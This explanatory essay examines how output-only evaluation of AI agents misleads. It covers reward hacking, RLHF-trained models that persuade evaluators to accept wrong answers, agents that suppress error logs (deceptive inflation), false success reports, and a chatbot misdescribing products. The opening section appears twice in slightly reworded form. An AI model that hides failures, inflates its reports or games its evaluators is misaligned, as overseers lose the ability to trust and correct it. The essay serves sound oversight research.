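# Where judging AI systems by their final outputs misleads

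## What does it mean to judge an AI system only by its output?

Output-only evaluation means judging an AI system's work by the finished product, without looking at how the system produced it. A programmer who accepts a patch because its tests pass is doing this, and so is a manager who judges a chatbot by the number of support tickets it has closed. People judged work this way long before AI, but it matters more now because AI systems carry out long pieces of work while nobody watches.

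Agents do most of that work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. The agent works in a loop. A language model writes text, usually with a request to use a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes again. The loop continues until the model stops or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A robot runs a similar loop with cameras and motors.

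A trajectory, or log, is the full record of what an agent saw, wrote and did during one run, in order. The end state is the condition of the files, database or physical scene when the agent stops. The agent's closing message is distinct from the end state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that ends its run by writing that it has booked a flight. The agent succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

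A process check is any check on the intermediate steps, which include actions, tool calls, logs and written reasoning. It can be as simple as a script that confirms the agent looked up a customer's identity, or as laborious as an engineer reading the whole log. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, mostly lack process checks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that most agent benchmarks reduce each run to a single pass or fail. They grant that this is simple and easy to apply at scale, but object that it doesn't show how the agent reached its result. For example, an agent that fixes a bug may have understood the code, or may have found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it.

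### Who or what does the judging

Common evaluators of AI outputs include people, test suites and AI judges. Developers calibrate the other evaluators against human judgments, but people are slow and expensive. Test suites are programs that check for particular conditions. They are fast and give the same answer every time, but they cover only what their author thought of. An AI judge is a language model that assesses whether another model's work succeeded. It can evaluate open-ended work such as reports, though its verdicts on the same work can vary.

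The last kind, a learned reward model, is trained on human ratings to predict the score a person would give. Developers use reward models in training, where there are too many outputs for people to rate. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that if the quality of an answer depends on something the human rater never saw, no function of what the rater did see can express it. Fitting the reward model better cannot remove this limit.

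Any of these evaluators may look at the output, the steps, or both, and any of them can accept faulty work (a false approval) or turn down sound work (a false rejection). False rejections are common too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader required 96.124991… and marked 96.12 wrong. It scored 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading and task faults and gave it a less restrictive setup. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. With those tasks removed, the share of tasks that a model could complete in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models. False rejections tend to come to light because a surprising failure prompts someone to open the log, which an approval rarely does.

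### Supervisors who cannot check everything

The underlying problem is scalable oversight, which means supervising a system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates it with a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's score would reflect how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug scores well on that signal but fails at the real goal. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture.

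The supervisor in that example lacks time, but *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses more on a supervisor who lacks knowledge. It defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. It tests this kind of supervision with a design called sandwiching, which uses a model that knows more than a typical person and less than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and then an expert or an answer key scores the answers. On two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, people working with an unreliable chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

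That is an encouraging result from a very small study. Each task had five participants and 100 questions, and the researchers excluded one participant per task who did too well unaided for the design to make sense. A multiple-choice answer is also much easier to examine than a day's work by an agent.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI agents' output threatens to overwhelm human review long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. Some of their evidence comes from staff at AI companies, including the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request,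 while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can do all that without understanding the work. Such testimony and usage figures show that reviewers read less than they used to, but don't measure how many errors get through as a result.

Runs are also getting longer, and one run can involve thousands of actions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a person. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

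The obvious remedy is to have the agent ask permission before each action, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to do this by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests. That proves little, since most commands are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so the 13.6% may well understate how careful developers are in their own projects. The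 decline over a session seems to me more telling, and it is what I would expect if people had stopped reading the requests.

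## What does it mean to judge an AI system only by its output?

Output-only evaluation means judging an AI system's work by the finished product, without looking at how the system produced it. A programmer does this when accepting a patch because its tests pass, and a manager does it when judging a chatbot by how many support tickets it has closed. People judged work this way long before AI, but it matters more now because AI systems carry out long pieces of work with nobody watching.

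Agents do most of that work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent works in a loop. A language model writes text, usually with a request to use a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes again. The loop continues until the model stops or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A robot runs a similar loop with cameras and motors.

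An agent's trajectory, or log, is the full record of what it saw, wrote and did during one run, in order. The end state is the condition of the files, database or physical scene when the agent stops. The agent's closing message is distinct from the end state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that ends its run by writing that it has booked a flight. The agent succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

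A process check is any check on the intermediate steps: actions, tool calls, logs or written reasoning. It can range from a simple script that confirms the agent looked up a customer's identity to an engineer reading the whole log. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, don't include process checks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that most agent benchmarks reduce each run to pass or fail. They grant that this is simple and easy to apply at scale. But they object that it leaves out how the agent passed, since an agent that fixes a bug may have understood the code, or may have found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it.

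### Who or what does the judging

The main evaluators of AI output include people, test suites and AI judges. Developers calibrate the other evaluators against human judgment, but people are slow and expensive. Test suites are programs that check for particular conditions. They are fast and give the same answer every time, but they cover only what their author thought of. An AI judge is a language model that decides whether another model's work succeeded. It can evaluate open-ended work such as reports, but its verdicts can vary from one reading to the next.

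The last kind is a learned reward model, which developers train on human ratings to predict the score a person would give. They use it in training, where there are too many outputs for people to rate by hand. Better fitting cannot fix a reward model when the quality of an answer depends on something the human rater never saw. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that no function of what the rater did see can express that quality.

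Any of these evaluators may look at the output, the steps, or both, and can err by accepting faulty work (a false approval) or rejecting sound work (a false rejection). False rejections are also common. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader marked 96.12 wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score was 95%. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. Once they removed those tasks, the average score of 13 models on a strict measure, success in all five of five attempts, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. False rejections tend to be discovered because a surprising failure prompts someone to open the log, which an approval rarely does.

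### Supervisors who cannot check everything

The underlying problem is what researchers call scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) explains it with the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's score would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. That would take too long to do for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. It could then score well by hiding the mess under the rug. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture.

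In that example, the supervisor lacks time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were more concerned with a supervisor who lacks knowledge. They defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. They tested it with a design called sandwiching, which uses a model more capable than a typical person but less so than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and their answers are then scored by an expert or against an answer key. On two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, people working with an unreliable chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

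That result is encouraging, but the study was very small, with five participants and 100 questions per task. The researchers also left out one participant per task who did too well without help for the design to make sense. And a multiple-choice answer is much easier to examine than a day's work by an agent.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. Some of their evidence comes from staff at AI companies, including the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that the AI completed most of a task from a high-level request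 while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can do all that without understanding the work. Such testimony and usage figures suggest that reviewers read less than they did, but do not show how many errors get through as a result.

Runs are also getting longer, and one run can involve thousands of actions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a person. By this measure, the length of tasks that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

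The obvious remedy is to have the agent ask permission before each action, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to do by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the 13.6% may well understate how careful developers are in their own projects.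 The drop in refusals during a session is more telling, and is what one would expect if people had stopped reading the requests.

Many developers don't approve each step an AI agent takes. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, newcomers to Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so they were still supervising it. But developers can only interrupt an agent if they are there while it works. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes waiting for review in the morning, when the easiest thing to review is the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers took a shortcut at this stage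 by assuming that code which passed its unit tests was correct.

### Four ways to approve a bad refund

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer bought two lamps at $40 each, returned one, and wants the money back. Under the shop's rules, the agent must first verify the customer's identity, refund only returned items, and send the money to the original card. An evaluator who looks only at the output could approve a bad run in four ways.

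**The output is wrong but looks right.** The agent refunds $80 for a $40 lamp, closes the ticket and sends the customer a polite, clear message. An evaluator would notice the error only by working out what the shop owed. Kirgis and colleagues list real logs in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. An automated check can miss this as easily as a person can. Anthropic's guide includes a sample refund task whose checks require a resolved ticket, a processed refund and an amount of no more than $100, so the $80 refund would pass.

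**The output is right only on the cases checked.** Before launch, the shop tries the agent on twenty old tickets, all from customers who paid by card, and it handles every one correctly. After launch, the agent wrongly refunds the full price in cash to the first customer who paid half with a gift voucher. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which are used only to check the finished work, make it harder for an agent to tailor its work to the checks, but they still cover only the situations that somebody wrote down.

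In a **corrupt success**, the end state is right, but the agent broke a rule or misinformed someone on the way. Here, the customer receives $40 on the correct card, but the agent never verified who was asking. The customer was genuine this time, but the agent would have done the same for an impostor with the order number.

**An agent can report a result it never produced.** In a false success, the agent says the task is done when the end state shows that it is not. For example, a refund tool returns an error, but the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. An evaluator who reads only the closing message will approve the agent's work, while checking the payment records would reveal the failure.

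Checking the end state more carefully would catch the $80 refund and the missing one, and a wider set of test tickets would probably catch the voucher problem. But only the trajectory can reveal the skipped identity check, because the payment records are the same whether or not the agent checked.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a success that depended on luck should count for less, because an evaluation is meant to predict how the agent will behave next time. They are answering the objection that "a win is a win", which here would mean that the skipped check did no harm because the right customer got the right money. Anthropic's guide warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that nobody anticipated, and advises that grading the product is often better than grading the path. Yet its own sample refund task requires a call to the identity-verification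 tool. These positions are compatible if we distinguish steps that are part of the job, such as verifying identity, from steps that are only the expected route.

### How many approvals are false?

An approval rate on its own says little about quality, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Let $s$ be the share of runs that are sound, $t$ the rate at which the evaluator accepts sound work, and $f$ the rate at which it accepts faulty work. The evaluator then accepts a share $st + (1-s)f$ of all runs, and the faulty share of the accepted work is

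$$\frac{(1-s)f}{st + (1-s)f}$$

In 1,000 refund runs with $s = 0.6$, $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.4$, the evaluator would accept 570 of the 600 sound runs and 160 of the 400 faulty ones. False approvals would make up 22% of the 730 total.

If $f$ rises to 0.6, perhaps because the reviewers are tired or the agent has become better at writing reassuring messages, the evaluator accepts 240 faulty runs. Total approvals rise to 810, and 30% of them are false. The approval rate goes from 73% to 81% even though the agent's work has not improved.

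These illustrative figures, all with $t = 0.95$, add two further cases:

| Situation (1,000 runs) | $s$ | $f$ | Accepted | Faulty among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.4 | 730 | 160 (22%) |
| Evaluator easier to fool | 0.60 | 0.6 | 810 | 240 (30%) |
| Agent really improves | 0.745 | 0.4 | 810 | 102 (13%) |
| Harder tasks, same evaluator | 0.30 | 0.4 | 565 | 280 (50%) |

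A manager who sees only the approval rate cannot tell the second row from the third. To tell them apart, someone has to check a sample of the accepted runs more thoroughly. The last row shows the risk of reusing an evaluator that did well on easy work. Its error rates are the same as at the start, but half of what it accepts is now faulty.

The formula treats all faults as equally easy to spot, but some are harder to spot than others. An evaluator that sees only the end state cannot tell whether a run skipped the identity check, so it accepts those runs as often as sound ones, and $f$ equals $t$. The fraction then reduces to $1-s$. If 40% of runs skip the check and are otherwise fine, 40% of the approved runs will also have skipped it.

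### Process and outcome

Much of the current vocabulary for distinguishing between judging results and judging steps comes from *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun for the research nonprofit Ought (2022). They placed AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust every part of a system according to how well the final result scores. At the other, people break the task into steps they understand and supervise each step. They expected most real systems to fall somewhere in between.

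One of Stuhlmüller and Byun's examples was the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers hadn't watched a series of similar telescopes succeed, but they expected this one to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood. Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for building AI this way. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, the outcome arrives too late to learn from. And where the outcome can be measured, a capable enough system will eventually find ways to game the measure.

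The essay was about how to build and train AI systems, and researchers have since run experiments comparing training on results with training on steps. Its argument applies only partly to evaluation, because an evaluator can check the steps of a system trained purely on results. A reasonable counterargument is that human attention is limited and may do more good when people use it to specify the desired outcome precisely. Stuhlmüller and Byun also admitted that the history of image recognition and language processing counted against their view. Researchers in those fields had started with structured systems made of understandable parts, but systems trained end to end on results replaced them because they worked much better.

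## Do people approve faulty work when they see only the result?

People often approve faulty work when they see only the result. In experiments that measured this directly, evaluators approved roughly 30% to 70% of the wrong answers, programs or assessments they examined. Whether training makes this worse is less clear. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce outputs that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate highly. If raters sometimes mistake bad work for good, a model can raise its score either by doing better work or by making its mistakes harder to see.

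### An experiment with hurried evaluators

The best-known test of this comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged the outputs of two small open models before and after RLHF. Llama-2-7B answered reading questions, and Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The programming puzzles came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. Both datasets have answer keys, so the researchers could count how often people were wrong.

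In the main training runs, the researchers tried two reward models for the questions instead of rewarding answers that matched the answer key. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two chatbots. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This was close to the number of tests people wrote in a pilot study, where they averaged 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

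Then 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts, dropped careless candidates after a trial round, and didn't reveal which version of the model had produced an output.

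| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, since the evaluators had only two answers to choose from. They worked at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

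Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had persuaded them. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions fitted the argument better, and one included statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained version also stuck to its answer, while the untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which alerted evaluators that something was wrong.

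The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them hard to read and relied on their own tests. One evaluator was certain that a program was correct after it passed all four tests the evaluator had written, but it failed almost three-quarters of the official tests.

The researchers also ran a control in which they rewarded the models for true correctness. Correctness went up, and false approvals rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

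### The story that the reward model never saw

When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) re-ran this experiment's code on the reading questions, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they traced this to text missing from the models' inputs during training. The software cut the stories off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of a typical passage, and left them out of the reward model's input entirely. GPT-4o judged that the shortened story did not settle the question in 86% to 88% of examples.

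Because the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full story to both models. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

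They also ran a version with the newer model but with stories again missing or shortened. Accuracy stayed near chance, which confirms that the full story mattered a great deal. Unlike in the original, though, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The original effect therefore depended partly on an old model or on details of the prompt. The critics also went too far when they attributed the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, since restoring the faults did not reproduce it.

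According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the limited information as part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check a long source either. This partly justifies withholding the passage from the reward model, but it does much less to explain why the model in training shouldn't see most of the story either. The critics also complain that the paper never mentioned these choices, although an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs and the passage isn't among them.

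The re-examination has large gaps of its own. It was done with little computing power, and each run took about three days on eight high-end chips. It did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the training on programs. For programs, it checked only the lengths. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, and the model's solutions could not exceed 384 tokens, which might have pushed the model toward dense code.

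People who had the passage in front of them accepted 70% of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to persuade, and that measurement holds whatever the faults in the model's training. The claim that ordinary RLHF produces such a model has much weaker support. For reading questions, the best evidence now points the other way, because a model that could see the story learned to get the answer right. The programming result is more reliable, since passing a couple of easy tests is a fairly realistic stand-in for a hurried review, but somebody should rerun the experiment without the length limits.

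Even before the model was trained on approval, evaluators accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs (the "before" figures in the table). These figures come from items that both versions of the model got wrong, which are probably harder than average.

### Why a partial view can reward concealment

A reward model that never sees the story is an extreme case of a problem that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had already analyzed mathematically. In their setup, the agent sees everything that happens, but the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log of messages, and has to guess the rest. Write $G(s)$ for the true value of a trajectory $s$, and $o(s)$ for what the evaluator sees of it. If $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to trajectory $s'$ after seeing $o$, then the evaluator's score is

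$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Standard RLHF treats these scores as the true values. Given enough feedback, it therefore favors the policy (way of acting) with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, even if another policy has a higher average $G$.

One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. An agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the user minds the concealment as well as the failure. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that successes appear in the log even when the agent suppresses error messages.

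When the agent hides a failure, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped. An evaluator who finds the two explanations equally likely will value this log at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 6) = -2$. An openly logged failure is worth $1 - 5 = -4$, so the evaluator prefers a log with no error message to one that honestly reports the failure.

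The next table gives the average value of each plan. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when only the drivers appear in the log.

| Plan | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install drivers and stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

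With 50% suspicion, training selects the plan that hides errors, although logging them is actually better. Training switches to the plan that logs errors when suspicion passes 5/6, or about 83%. Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, which occurs when a policy has both a higher apparent value and a higher average overestimate by the evaluator than the policy that is actually best. Here the evaluator overestimates the plan that hides errors by 1.5 points and doesn't overestimate the plan that logs them.

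More suspicion would solve this case but cause problems in others. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The agent should install the drivers and stop, for a true value of 1. But to an evaluator with 90% suspicion, stopping looks like a cover-up and scores −4.4. Trying CUDA with the errors on display scores $0.1 \times 11 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -2.5$, so training favors an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that nothing is hidden. This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to reduce the evaluator's underestimate. In a milder form, an agent prints long, unwanted logs to prove that it did its job.

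The main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same observations. If a policy looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

The theorem describes what training rewards in the limit of unlimited feedback, not how often real systems hide errors. The evaluator in the model also never learns the agent's habits. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaved would score it correctly on average without observing anything. Real evaluators are somewhere in between. For example, a person who discovers one suppressed error will be more suspicious of the next log that shows no errors.

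If developers knew what evaluators believed about the steps they didn't see, they could correct for it. In small simulations, this correction led to the best policy in three of four cases, though the researchers attributed one of those to luck. It failed in the CUDA example with 50% suspicion. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback could show which the user preferred. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further but is also theoretical. Measuring what a real evaluator believes about thousands of unseen steps seems very hard.

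Evaluators can also err by judging too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the products' specifications. When raters judged the chatbot right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the shopper fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. When raters first saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out, satisfaction and real benefit both rose.

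A language model did the rating during training, although an online study with human participants also favored the delayed ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top rating, but in a marketplace test the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true statements that mislead. In the remedy that Liang and colleagues tested, raters still judged outcomes, but they waited to see the result, and nobody had to inspect how the chatbot arrived at its advice.

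### How well do experts judge finished work?

Professionals with more time should judge finished work better than freelancers with three minutes. The largest source of evidence on how they grade it is OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which consists of tasks collected from people in 44 occupations, such as lawyers, nurses and engineers. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled work from AI models and a human expert. They rated the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases.

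The grading was thorough. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. Even so, two experts grading the same deliverable agreed only 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Two people picking winners at random would agree 50% of the time.

The researchers also asked new experts to review deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost to the human. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought the model's version was better. About 29% called the model's work unfit for use, including roughly 3% who called it catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Most of the rest found it usable but weaker. Because this review covered only losses, it can shed light on false rejections but not on false approvals. Given how often experts disagreed,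 many of the wins would presumably be reversed too. A win also means only that a grader preferred the model's version, which may still contain a serious mistake.

Presentation seems to have mattered a lot. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers prompted it to check its work, mostly for formatting errors. Layout is part of professional work, so this doesn't prove that style fooled anyone. Style could also reveal which model had made a deliverable, and Grok's output sometimes included its name.

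Other researchers have since replaced the professionals with AI judges to save money. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three AI judges agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of comparisons, but judges that agree may share the same blind spots.

The simplest way to measure false approvals is to plant errors, so that researchers know which items are wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI assessments of teaching videos. Experts gave a low agreement rating to only 44% of the planted errors, and to 10% of the correct assessments. Bigger errors were easier to spot, but the experts still missed 45% of those that were off by four points. They also seldom acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

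People can also misjudge work when they have all the evidence in view. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists had the full image in front of them, but many still went along with the wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced ones, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't carry over to hospitals.

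People can mistake a faulty mathematical proof for a correct one, even though a written proof lays out its whole argument. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. Scientific American reported that experts were soon questioning several solutions that had at first looked credible. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company initially thought its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by mathematicians.

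Models have become far better at mathematics since then, but reviewers still miss mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI refereeing tool, OSVerify, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven later OpenAI preprints on major problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The main conclusions all survived correction, so a reader would have been right to accept the headline results but wrong to accept the proofs as written.

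Some experts also approve work they know they can't assess. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists evaluated AI-written critiques of research papers. One scientist marked three critiques correct, commenting each time that the critique seemed reasonable but the analysis was outside their expertise. This is only anecdotal evidence.

All of these errors were visible in the work or in the evidence beside it, but an omission may not be. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with legal drafting, points out that a reviewer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in a brief reveals that it leaves out a controlling precedent. A reviewer can find such a gap only by redoing the research or by already knowing the missing law. The paper goes slightly too far in arguing that redoing the research is the only way, since it also cites a New York judge who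 noticed that AI-generated filings ignored controlling appellate decisions.

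## How often is code that passes its tests still faulty?

When researchers rechecked AI-written code that had passed a leading benchmark's tests, they found that 8% to 22% of it was wrong or incomplete. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing code, partly because some of it was untidy even though it worked. Most of this evidence concerns one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and models from before 2026.

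### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task begins with a real issue, such as a bug report, that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have since resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grading software then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass on a correct fix. The other passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken features that already worked. Nobody reads the patch, which succeeds only if every test passes.

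The tests come from the developer's pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the project. The developer wrote them to check one particular fix, so they can miss the ways a different fix goes wrong, or require details that a different fix has no reason to share. The agent can't tailor its code to held-out tests, as agents sometimes do with visible ones, unless it saw the task in training.

OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original 2,294 SWE-bench tasks. The reviewers mainly screened out vague issues and tests that would reject valid fixes. They were less concerned with tests that would accept faulty fixes, so the "Verified" label doesn't guarantee that code passing a task's tests is correct.

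### Would maintainers merge the code?

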